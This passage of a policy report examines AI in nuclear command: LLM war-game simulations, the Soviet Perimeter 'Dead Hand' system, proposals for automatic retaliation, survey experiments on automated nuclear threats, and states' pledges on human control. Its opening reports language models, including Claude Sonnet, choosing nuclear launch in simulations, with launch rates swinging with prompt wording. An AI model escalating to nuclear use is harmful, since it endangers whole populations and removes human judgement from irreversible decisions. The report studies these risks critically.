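Simulations are better for finding possible outcomes than for estimating how likely they are. Suppose that in one run out of 500, a conventional attack on a radar station convinces the other side that a nuclear attack has begun. Planners can read through the run, judge whether the steps are plausible, and change the plan if they all are, without knowing whether the real chance is 0.2% or 20%.

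The percentage of simulations that end in nuclear use deserves much less trust. If 300 of 1,000 simulations ended that way, the margin of error would be only about three percentage points. But in Touchent's experiment, telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate by 53 points. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't correct an error caused by the prompt.

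Peters also wants models to forecast an enemy's reactions during a war, when planners would have less time to look for such errors. The tournament gives some reason for caution. Payne counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 50 points of the opponent's actual move on a scale that reached 1,000. By that measure, the three models were accurate 51 to 66% of the time. Gemini twice forecast that GPT-5.2 would stop short of nuclear use or all-out war on the turn when all-out war came, although in at least one of those cases an accident had made the attack larger than GPT-5.2 had chosen. The models were also predicting other models, so even a high score would not have shown that they could predict a human leader.

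In peacetime, a government could search thousands of simulation runs for mistakes in its own plans. It could also search them for conditions in which a first strike could destroy a rival's nuclear forces, and a rival that learned of this would have good reason to feel less secure.

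## Automatic retaliation: the case for it and the case against

A government that fears losing its leaders or its missiles in a surprise attack could let a machine order retaliation. This would be full decision substitution, since no human would judge at the time whether the attack was real or how to respond. Supporters think guaranteed retaliation would deter attacks. The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine, and two American analysts proposed a more ambitious one in 2019.

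### How Perimeter works

In the 1970s Soviet planners worried that an American strike could kill the political leadership and the General Staff before either had ordered retaliation. Perimeter was their backup. It includes a command missile, which carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcasts the launch order as it flies over the country. RBC's Russian explainer *Что такое система «Мертвая рука» («Периметр») и как она работает* describes a 1984 test in which a command missile took off near Polotsk in Belarus and sent the order to an ICBM at Baikonur in Kazakhstan, which then hit a test range in Kamchatka. Perimeter entered service in January 1985.

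Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, and Horowitz and colleagues, who drew on interviews with former Soviet officers, describe roughly this sequence:

1. The leadership activates the system with a "preliminary command", normally after early-warning sensors have detected a missile attack.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
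3. The system checks whether it still has contact with the General Staff.
4. If there have been explosions and the leadership is silent, launch authority passes to duty officers in a protected bunker.
5. If the officers order a launch, command missiles transmit the order, and surviving silo missiles fire without their crews doing anything.

Accounts differ on what happens when the system checks its link to the General Staff. According to Horowitz and colleagues, it waits between 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt, and transfers authority if none comes. In the account that HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System* reproduces, it waits only if the link still works, and shuts down if there are no further signs of attack, on the assumption that leaders are alive. If the link is dead, it transfers authority at once. The difference matters for accidents because leaders who are alive but confused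 might fail to send an order to halt, and in the second account a working link could prevent the transfer without one.

*Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, which summarises David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, states that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system, had second thoughts, and left the decision to three officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker. Nobody further down could stop a mistaken order from them, because the command missiles bypass the launch crews. But the officers would have more time than an American president facing incoming missiles. Their bunker should withstand a direct hit, and their weapons would already have survived an attack, so they could spend a while trying other radio channels before deciding.

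### What Russia has today

In September 2026 three news organisations published an investigation of Object 1335, a command post inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Danwatch, one of the three, drew on millions of procurement documents for *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026). LB.ua's *Медіа* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, lists orders between 2018 and 2024 for at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,500 tonnes of cement and about 600 km of electric cable. It also reports, citing Russian military publications, that the system returned to combat readiness in 2023.

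Podvig replies that Russia never switched the system off, so it cannot have reactivated it. A poster showing the history of the military unit at the site indicates that the bunker has operated for years, and it is only one of several reserve command posts. The commander of Russia's missile forces also confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed. Orders for steel and cement are good evidence that Russia enlarged the bunker, but they can't show whether a human still has to approve a launch.

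The evidence on that question comes mainly from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on Perimeter and later helped upgrade it. He wrote that the system can now work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. According to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026), a human makes the final decision in the automated mode. In the automatic mode, once leaders switch the system on, it retaliates without another human decision if the programmed conditions are met.

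Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Soviet Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memo that a proposal for automatic retaliation had received too little attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched on the automatic mode only when war seemed imminent, and would have told the adversary. Podvig takes the memo as evidence that the Soviet Union did not operate Perimeter this way, although he thinks the country had the technical ability to do so by the 1980s. It is not publicly known which mode Russia would use in a war today.

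Khodorkovsky calls the difference between the modes enormous, because a person can hesitate and check the information again. Podvig considers it small, since an officer deep in a mountain might simply turn a key when a red light comes on. How much the difference matters depends on the officers' orders and on what else they can see or hear. Podvig worries more about the preliminary command, because leaders would have to issue it within minutes, relying on warning data that computers had already processed.

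### The case for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, proposed that the United States consider an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response from options the president had approved in advance, and order it. Their case rests on four premises:

1. New weapons are shrinking the time between warning and impact.
2. A first strike could kill American leaders or cut them off from their forces.
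3. An enemy that doubts the United States would retaliate is more likely to attack.
4. A machine that is certain to retaliate removes that doubt.

Lowther and McGiffin offer automatic retaliation as one of four options. The others are a stronger second strike, attacking first if intelligence warns of an attack, and placing American missiles close enough to rivals to push them into arms control. The two authors concede that AI often fails and that a system could not learn from repeated nuclear wars as a program learns from repeated games of Go.

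The proposed American system would respond to its own assessment of an incoming attack, whereas Perimeter responds only after nuclear explosions.

| Arrangement | What has to happen before a launch | Who decides at the time | Could a false missile warning alone cause a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, automated mode | Activation, nuclear explosions and lost contact with leaders | Officers in a bunker | No |
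| Perimeter, automatic mode | Activation, nuclear explosions and lost contact with leaders | Nobody | No |
| Lowther and McGiffin's system | Software concludes that an attack is on its way | Nobody | Yes |
| Launch authority delegated to commanders | Lost contact with leaders and signs of nuclear explosions | Senior officers | No |

None of the false alarms of 1960, 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 involved a nuclear explosion, so Perimeter would not have launched in response to them even in its automatic mode. A machine that acted on missile warnings might have launched in several of those cases, depending on which data it relied on.

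### Other ways to guarantee retaliation

Some warning times are shrinking, but less than Lowther and McGiffin suggest. They quote an estimate of six minutes for a hypersonic cruise missile. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 550 km in six minutes, so it would have to be launched from near its target. A missile from a nearby submarine could already arrive that quickly. Hypersonic gliders aimed at the United States are launched on ordinary ICBMs and travel at broadly similar speeds. Ground radars would detect the gliders later than ballistic warheads because gliders fly lower, but infrared satellites would still detect the launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning, but then an AI system would have nothing to respond to either.

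Short warning is also mainly a problem for missiles that must leave their silos before they are hit. American submarines at sea, which should stay well hidden for now, can retaliate after an attack has landed. Lowther and McGiffin accept that a stronger second strike could deter an attack. They object that many Americans would die before the response, that the attack could kill the country's leaders and damage its forces, and that the necessary changes, such as mobile land-based missiles, would radically alter existing plans. But automatic retaliation does not intercept incoming missiles, so it too could save those Americans only by deterring the attack.

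The danger to leaders is real, and for decades the United States has addressed it by delegating launch authority. Blair (1993) described American arrangements as a doomsday machine with fewer gadgets and more people. Commanders traditionally had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's sensors test for nearly the same conditions, but under the American arrangements an officer would judge whether they had been met. Delegation gives more people the authority to launch, so it has its own risk of error or misuse. That risk has to be compared with the risk of a software fault, which could be present in every copy of a program.

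An order from a surviving leader or commander is useless if it can't reach the forces. Automation can help deliver it without making any decision about war. Horowitz and colleagues suggest using uncrewed aircraft to replace lost communications satellites, and networks that repair themselves after jamming or an attack. They also describe an American system from 1968 that could transmit a launch message once a person had activated it, even if the command centres were later destroyed. A country could copy Perimeter's command missiles for the same purpose and leave out the automatic trigger.

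It is plausible that doubt about retaliation makes an attack more likely, but the remaining doubt may be small. Suppose an enemy believes there is a 95% chance of American retaliation, and an automatic system would raise this to 99%. It is hard to imagine many leaders who would accept a 95% chance of their country's destruction but not a 99% chance.

A machine may not remove the enemy's doubt about retaliation. The enemy has to believe that the machine exists, is switched on and will work, and Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state can't easily demonstrate what its software would do. They compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window for the other driver to see. An enemy might also think it could hack the machine. Luke O'Brien replied to Lowther and McGiffin within a month in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), which argues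 against an American dead hand.

Perimeter's history suggests a better argument for automation. The Soviet Union did not announce the system, although an attacker seems unlikely to be deterred by a system it doesn't know about. According to Horowitz and colleagues, former officers explained that its purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders. A leader who expects retaliation to happen anyway does not have to launch the country's missiles on an ambiguous warning for fear of losing them. Automating retaliation could therefore protect human judgement about whether a warning is real.

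This argument is strong for a country without secure submarines. But it supports a system that waits for nuclear explosions, not one that fires on warning, and officers with delegated authority could provide much of the same reassurance. Podvig also writes that Soviet forces had, since the early 1970s, planned mainly to absorb an attack before retaliating. Perimeter entered service more than a decade later, so it can't have created that policy, though it probably supported it.

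### When people ignore the procedure

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, defends human departures from procedure in *Salvific User Error*, a 2026 article in the journal *Survival* that the Russian-language news outlet RTVI quoted at length. He draws on the deterrence theorists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling to argue that deterrence depends on time, communication and the chance to reassess. A person under pressure can doubt an instruction and wait. Orlando thinks hesitation and fear help keep deterrence stable, although an engineer might see them as faults.

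Petrov's decision in 1983 is one of Orlando's main examples. Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if Petrov had reported an attack, as procedure required. That claim is too strong if Podvig is right that the Soviet Union planned mainly to absorb an attack before retaliating.

Another case fits Orlando's argument better. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, described how the missile forces' command centre once issued a preliminary command by mistake. Podvig reports that only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. Khodorkovsky places the incident in the 1970s. Software programmed to obey would have raised readiness in every division, although a launch would still have required further steps.

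The same scepticism might have led the commanders to ignore a genuine command. Human judgement can also be worse than a machine's, as it was when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. Orlando's case is therefore stronger as an argument about retaliation than as one about human judgement in general. When a warning might be false, waiting can still leave submarines to respond if the attack is real, but nobody can take back a mistaken launch.

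Orlando also argues that AI handles new situations badly, citing its trouble with CAPTCHA puzzles and ChatGPT-4's inability to explain its thinking. These examples have dated quickly, because newer models handle unfamiliar problems much better. But a more capable model would not necessarily solve the problem. If designers let the model depart from its instructions when something seemed wrong, retaliation would no longer be certain, which would defeat the system's purpose. If they did not, the model would carry out mistaken instructions as well as correct ones.

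He argues that states can never be sure their rivals have kept AI out of launch decisions, and that an attacker who suspects an automatic response, free of conscience or hesitation, will be more careful. He calls this a modified "madman theory", after the idea that a leader can gain from seeming irrational. If he is right, a country gets some of the deterrent benefit of automatic retaliation from suspicion alone, without building the system or accepting the risk that it will launch by accident.

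### Errors that nobody can stop

Critics worry about automatic launch partly because a rule can't account for events its designers did not foresee. Suppose a terrorist nuclear bomb or a nuclear weapons accident destroyed a capital city during a crisis in which leaders had already activated a system like Perimeter. The system would correctly detect a nuclear explosion and the loss of contact with the leadership, and in automatic mode it would retaliate against a country that had done nothing. An officer might not know who was responsible either, but could notice that there had been only one explosion and wait for news.

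Automation also removes the pauses in which people catch mistakes. Horowitz and colleagues use the engineering term "tight coupling" for a system in which one action directly causes the next, with little time to intervene. They recall that in 2007 a software fault simultaneously disabled navigation, fuel systems and some communications on eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line. A similar fault in launch software could affect an entire missile force before anyone understood what had happened.

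The danger grows if both rivals automate, because each system reacts to the other. Suppose two countries have alert levels from 0 to 5, where 5 means launch, and each country's software sets its own level one step above its rival's. A faulty radar reading moves country A from 0 to 1. Country B goes to 2, A to 3, B to 4, and A to 5. Leaders would have four hours to telephone each other if officials took an hour over each of the four steps after the radar error, but only 40 seconds if software took ten seconds over each.

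Both programs in this example work as their designers intended, so testing either one alone would reveal no fault. The designers would need to test them together, but neither government would give its rival a copy. In the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices recovered the same day and exchanges could cancel some of the worst trades, but nuclear strikes launched by two automatic systems could not be undone.

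Systems that wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating would interact less, because neither would respond to the other's alert level. An accidental launch by one side would still start a war, because the other side's system would detect genuine explosions and retaliate.

An automatic system also cannot negotiate. An attacker might offer a ceasefire after a single strike, or explain that a rogue commander had fired without orders. Surviving leaders could accept, demand compensation or retaliate on a smaller scale. But if the attack had cut their link to the automatic system, they might be unable to stop it from retaliating. Designers could include a way to cancel retaliation remotely, though an enemy would then have a strong incentive to find and use it. The same inflexibility would make automation attractive to a state that wanted to threaten its neighbours.

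### How safe would the machine have to be?

Even if an automatic retaliation system reduces the risk of attack, it has to prevent more wars than it starts. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a nuclear attack without the system, *r* the share of that risk the system removes, and *q* the yearly chance that the system launches by accident. If an accidental launch is as bad as an attack, the system is worth having only if *q* is less than *ra*.

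As an invented example, suppose the risk of attack is 1 in 10,000 a year and automation halves it. The machine then prevents one attack every 20,000 years on average, so accidental launches have to be rarer than that. Engineers would need to run the machine for about 60,000 years without an accident to show this with 95% confidence. If the true accident rate were 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of *N* years without an accident would be (1 − 1/20,000)^*N*, which falls to 5% only when *N* is about 60,000.

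| Yearly risk of attack (invented) | Share removed by the machine | Accidental launch must stay below | Failure-free years needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Half | 1 in 20,000 a year | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | One tenth | 1 in 100,000 a year | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | 1 in 2,000 a year | 6,000 |
| 1 in 100 | Half | 1 in 200 a year | 600 |

The one-tenth row may be closest to the American situation, because submarines already make retaliation very likely, so a machine would have less risk to remove. Perimeter has operated since 1985 without a known accidental launch. At the same level of confidence, that record would rule out only accident rates above about 1 in 14 a year. For nearly all that time, the system was also probably inactive and left the final decision to officers.

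Supporters of automation could reply that the machine need not run all the time. If leaders switched it on for one week per decade on average, and nearly all the risk of attack fell in those weeks, the accident limit would be 1 in 2,000 for each active week. Demonstrating this would take 6,000 weeks without a failure, or about 115 years. That is a great improvement and a good reason to confine automatic operation to a crisis, as the Soviet proposal did. But the test weeks would have to resemble real crises, with exercises, jamming, frightened operators and perhaps conventional attacks.

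Running 1,000 copies of the machine for 60 years would be quicker than waiting, but copies that received the same sensor data would all meet the same unusual moonrise or software fault, so they would not amount to 1,000 independent tests. Engineers could also measure how often each part fails and combine the results, but this works only for failures that somebody has thought of. The machine might be allowed a higher risk because it would replace people who also make mistakes. If the existing system had a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of a mistaken launch, and the machine eliminated that risk, its own limit would rise from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 14,000, but proving that it met this limit would still be infeasible.

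The trade-off could get worse if a rival responded by building a similar machine. If the second machine did not further reduce the total risk of attack, and an accident with either machine led to war, their combined accident rate would have to stay below the original limit. Each machine would then need an accident rate below 1 in 40,000 a year.

### Who would accept the risk

Horowitz and colleagues argue that states are most likely to accept these dangers if they fear losing their ability to retaliate. A state that expects to lose its weapons or command system might automate its early warning to respond faster, or move towards automatic launch. States with secure forces have less reason to do so, because they would gain little from automation and still risk an accident. This conclusion is theoretical and rests on few cases, since only one country is known to have built a system like Perimeter.

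According to RBC, the Soviet Union had about 40,100 nuclear warheads in 1986, a year after its Perimeter retaliation system entered service, compared with 23,300 for the United States. Soviet leaders had plenty of weapons but feared that nobody would be alive to order their use. Protected command posts and reliable communications could have eased that fear, but more warheads would not have.

States with small arsenals may have both worries. Fair Observer's *What Are Your Plans for Doomsday?* (May 2026) points to a new North Korean "Dead Hand" doctrine. The doctrine does not by itself show that an automatic system exists, since it could rely on officers with orders issued in advance. A poorer state would find it harder to afford the separate sensors and long testing that make accidents less likely, so the governments most tempted by automatic retaliation may be those least able to build it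 safely. Better surveillance of their leaders and launchers would increase the temptation, even if the watching state had no plan to attack.

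## Automated launch as a threat against other states

The Soviet Union built Perimeter to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government could also use automatic launch to get its way in a conflict it had started, by threatening nuclear war if anyone interfered. Critics of automatic retaliation worry that a machine can't reconsider, but a government making this kind of threat would build the system for that reason.

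### Giving up control in order to be believed

Some threats are inherently believable. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. A nuclear threat is especially hard to believe if carrying it out would bring nuclear retaliation, because the opponent knows that the leaders who made the threat would have strong reasons to back down when the time came.

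Schelling's answer was that a government could close off its own retreat. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight if the enemy keeps advancing, so the enemy decides whether there will be a battle. The same applies in chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other to swerve or crash.

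Governments have other ways to limit their own choices, such as making threats in public, putting forces on high alert or delegating launch authority to officers. But as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction*, each of these still leaves the decision to a human, who may see that launching would be suicidal. A computer does not take this into account unless it is programmed to.

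Suppose a government has seized territory worth 10 points to it and would lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war. If a rival intervenes, a leader who still has a choice will give up the territory, so the rival can intervene safely. If a machine will automatically launch in response to intervention, the rival should stay out to avoid nuclear war. But the government gains only 10 points if the rival stays out and loses 1,000 if it doesn't, so switching on the machine is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival intervenes anyway is below about 1%.

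Schelling doubted that adversaries would believe such threats. He expected the Soviets to assume that American leaders would think again and find a way to give them "one more chance". In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." His colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling noted that Khrushchev might not have had any such missiles then. He accepted that displays like this could intimidate people, but thought that a government that had to appear responsible couldn't rely on them for long.

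Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, took the idea to its extreme in 1960. In a passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), he imagined a computer that would follow world affairs and blow up the world if it detected the Soviet Union committing any act on a forbidden list. Kahn meant this as a warning. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine, he wrote, and the two lists would almost certainly conflict, since the first rule on each would probably forbid the other side to build one. Neither side could then back down, as when both drivers in a game of chicken throw away their steering wheels.

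### Testing the threat on voters and politicians

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory in three survey experiments in Britain. All three described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin still led Russia, and the war in Ukraine had formally ended in 2025. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain would be obliged to help defend it.

An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), describes three kinds of threat:

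- **Ambiguous:** Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, but did not mention nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit, under human control:** Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was doing either of these things.
- **Explicit and automated:** Putin made the same nuclear threat and announced that AI would carry it out if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

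In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on.

Members of the public read the ambiguous version and then one of the two explicit versions, assigned at random. The first survey stated outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second left out that statement, which made the contrast less stark and the test harder. Members of Parliament (MPs) read all three versions in the second survey's wording, with the two explicit ones in random order.

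The table shows how answers changed when the explicit threat was automated instead of under Putin's control.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Support for defying the threat | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
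| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO complies | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

In the first survey, the share of people strongly opposed to defying Russia rose from 10.9% to 20% when the threat was automated. The second survey found a small change in the same direction that could have been due to chance. Some of the first result may therefore have depended on the blunt statement that a computer would decide.

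The MPs' results are harder to interpret. They thought Russia about equally likely to carry out either explicit threat, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. The fall of nine percentage points represents about ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would appear only about 2% of the time. On the full seven-point scale, though, the average answer moved by just 0.18 points.

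Simply mentioning nuclear weapons also had a large effect. In the first survey, 35% of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the ambiguous threat, compared with 56% for the explicit threats. Support for defying Russia was 54% under the ambiguous threat and 45% under the explicit ones. A government could get much of this benefit by making an explicit threat without automating launch.

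### Why would anyone back down?

The theory predicts that people back down because they believe the machine will launch. In the first survey, this belief accounted for more than a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to defy Russia, which leaves much of the effect unexplained. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may also lead a target to back down.

That suggestion has a weakness, because a threat should work only if complying makes the target safer. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO defied the threat, and the perceived chance of an accident by more than 13 points if NATO complied. By these estimates, complying protected NATO no more than it would have without automation. Similarly, in the MPs' answers, defying the threat added about 12 points of risk when Putin was in control (38.5 minus 26.3) and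 about 11 when the machine was (39.1 minus 28.2).

People may not have compared the two risks in this way. They may also have assumed that Russia would switch off the machine once the crisis ended, so giving in would remove the danger sooner. But if Russia needed the machine to keep NATO out of Estonia permanently, the risk of an accident would last as long as the occupation.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two other explanations for the MPs' answers. Because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test either.

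### How far the results reach

The experiments are good evidence that automation can change what people say about a nuclear threat, but weaker evidence about what a government would do. Few MPs are nuclear experts, and most would have no direct part in the decision. A prime minister would have intelligence briefings, allies to consult, and some idea of whether Putin was likely to leave such a machine switched on.

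Britain is also only one target, and its nuclear weapons and treaty obligation to Estonia give it reasons to stand firm. A country with neither might be easier to frighten, though ordinary nuclear threats might already frighten it enough. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since. People may now find it easier to believe that a state could automate a launch, but they may also trust the software more and fear accidents less.

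The most important limitation is that participants could take the machine's existence for granted. In a real crisis, a threatened government might first try to find out whether the machine existed.

### The temptation to bluff

A leader could announce an automatic system and leave it switched off. If the rival backed down, the bluff would have achieved as much as a working system. If the rival intervened anyway, the leader could retreat and survive, though embarrassed. In the first survey, 42 to 47% of people still supported defying the explicit threats. These figures don't measure the chance that a government would intervene, but they suggest that a leader could rarely be confident that this chance was below a limit like the 1% in the invented example. Rivals know that bluffing is therefore much safer than building the system.

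A state would find it difficult to prove that its automated launch system is real. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that no state is likely to show an enemy its source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. A government could test the system openly, or announce it publicly to put its own reputation at stake. The claim might also be more believable from a leader who was losing a war or distrusted the army.

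Even a successful test would not rule out a hidden off switch. An off switch makes the machine safer, but it means the leader still has the choice they claimed to have given up. The opponent could intervene and expect the leader to use the switch in time. Removing the switch would make the threat more convincing, but then no one could stop a mistaken launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a state's claim to have automated its launch can work as a threat even if the target only half believes it, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose the target government thinks there is a 20% chance that a human leader would carry out a threat, a 90% chance that a machine would, and a 30% chance that the machine is on. It would then put the overall chance of a launch at 41% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), about twice the 20% for a human alone. But the surveys didn't test whether people respond this way, because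 everyone who read about the machine was told that it was on.

In the closest real case, the threat achieved little. In the summer of 2025, during a public quarrel over Ukraine, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev told President Trump to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, according to Avaz's *Medvedev podsjetio Trampa na ruski sistem "Mrtva ruka"*. Trump did not soften his position. He announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions", according to TRT World's *Trump sends US nuclear submarines to 'appropriate regions' after Medvedev threats*. The case is a poor test of the theory because Medvedev named no forbidden act and did not say the system was switched on, but it shows that a target may answer such a threat with one of its own.

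Medvedev has continued to make nuclear threats. In November 2026 he wrote that NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike, as Sanders (2026) reported in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*. Each threat that Russia doesn't carry out may make the next one harder to believe. A leader whose threats were losing credibility would have more reason to claim that a machine now decides whether to launch, but the earlier unfulfilled threats would make that claim look like another bluff.

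### What the threat would cost

In the first survey, explicit nuclear threats made people see Russia as more dangerous than the ambiguous threat did. They also increased support for significantly higher defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly strengthen these effects, possibly because opinions were already close to the ends of the scales and had little room to move. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a rival's extra military spending takes years to matter, whereas a leader in a crisis wants results immediately.

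An accident would do far more harm. The machine in the Estonian scenario would launch as soon as warning systems reported a single NATO missile, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war even if NATO had decided to comply. Russian crews mistook a research rocket for a missile in 1995, when there was no crisis between Russia and NATO. With a human in control, Russia could make the same threat and still survive such a mistake.

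Kahn said a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, a list that Wohlstetter (2010) collects in *Herman Kahn*. An automated threat would be frightening and inexorable, and perhaps persuasive and cheap, but it would be prone to accidents and hard to control. Kahn also warned against making an enemy so anxious that it turned to drastic measures. A country that expected the machine to launch by mistake eventually might decide that attacking or hacking it was less dangerous than living with it.

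### What threatened states could do

In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz propose that governments announce that they will penalise any state they find building an automatic launch system, for example with economic sanctions. Sanctions might discourage a cautious government, but they seem unlikely to stop one that is prepared to invade a NATO member.

Another recommendation is that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike capability. A state that is sure it can retaliate has less need to automate retaliation. However, this removes only the defensive motive for automation. A state with perfectly secure submarines could still want automation to make an offensive threat believable, because nobody expects its leaders to choose nuclear war over a small territory.

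They also propose a legally binding ban on automated launch, although they accept that checking compliance might be impossible. It could help that a state has to reveal an automated launch system to use it as a threat. If the ban covered announcing such a system as well as having one, other governments could respond without first finding out whether the announcement was a bluff.

Finally, Schwartz and Horowitz want NATO to rehearse its response in war games, while keeping its own launch decisions under human control. *Out of the Loop* suggests that threatened governments could also declare beforehand that they will not back down, though this carries a risk of escalation. Such a declaration might influence a leader who is still deciding whether to switch on an automated launch system, but it would have no effect on the system once it was running. Each side would therefore have a reason to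 commit itself early, before diplomats had learned what the other might accept.

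## What states have promised and how human control could be checked

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed, in some form, the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Some of these promises cover only that decision. Others also cover "critical" actions before and after it, but leave those actions undefined. Nearly all the AI with a documented purpose in nuclear command is used before that decision, in warning and intelligence, where a promise about launch has little effect.

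### What the promises cover

The United States has made the most detailed promise. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Su and colleagues quote, the Biden administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

"Informing" extends the promise to warnings and advice, and "executing" extends it to the crews who carry out an order. But both depend on what counts as "critical". Suppose software merges satellite and radar data before the crew at NORAD sees either. Two officials could both claim to be keeping the promise while disagreeing about whether a person must check the merging. One might insist on a check because the crew's confidence rests on the merging, which makes it critical. The other might call it routine processing and treat only the crew's report as critical.

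The Trump administration skipped the nuclear posture review that every administration since 1994 had carried out, according to a 2025 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The 2022 wording is therefore still the fullest American text, though a previous administration wrote it.

In March 2026 STRATCOM's commander said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it analyse large amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). STRATCOM does more than run nuclear forces, so the remark does not show that AI is part of the launch process. But because the command already relies on AI, the missing definition of "critical" is a practical problem.

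In a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Britain, France and the United States promised "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. "Involvement" could mean very little, although "control" sounds stronger than keeping a human in the loop. Su and colleagues find that no state has fully explained which actions it means. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command in 2025, the British defence ministry replied that research into the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way, which suggests that Britain had not yet settled all its limits on such uses.

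In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". RSIS stresses that this covers only the decision, although both countries have been exploring AI for other parts of nuclear command. Both governments could claim to have kept this commitment even if software detected an attack, ranked the possible responses and recommended one, and a president approved it within forty seconds.

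The statement may not rule out automatic retaliation. A leader who switched on a system like Perimeter in its automatic mode could claim that a human had made the decision in advance. The American review and the three-country paper deal with this better because they also require human involvement in carrying out the decision. A clearer rule would require a person to decide on a launch after the event that prompted it.

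China's November 2025 arms control white paper returned to a broader phrase that China had used at the UN in 2021, human control over "relevant weapon systems". Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may change. The white paper may have used general language because it covers all of arms control, and China has not publicly withdrawn the 2024 statement. But the phrase does not specify whether nuclear weapons are included, and China has not made clear what it means by human control.

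### Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Russia has made no comparable promise. The commander of its missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in a December 2024 interview that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because AI was not yet well enough understood even for some routine tasks. That judgement could change as the technology improves. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) reports that Russian experts agree human judgement should and will stay central. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but it does not bind the government, and the evidence for a system that could retaliate automatically is stronger for Russia than for any other country.

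India's position has become clearer. Su and colleagues found no official Indian stance in October 2025. A year later Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India at the UN, endorsed the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). Like the statement by Biden and Xi, the principle covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

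Pakistan and 62 other countries endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), but China and India have not. Saltini writes that the non-binding blueprint contains wording similar to that of the American, British and French paper.

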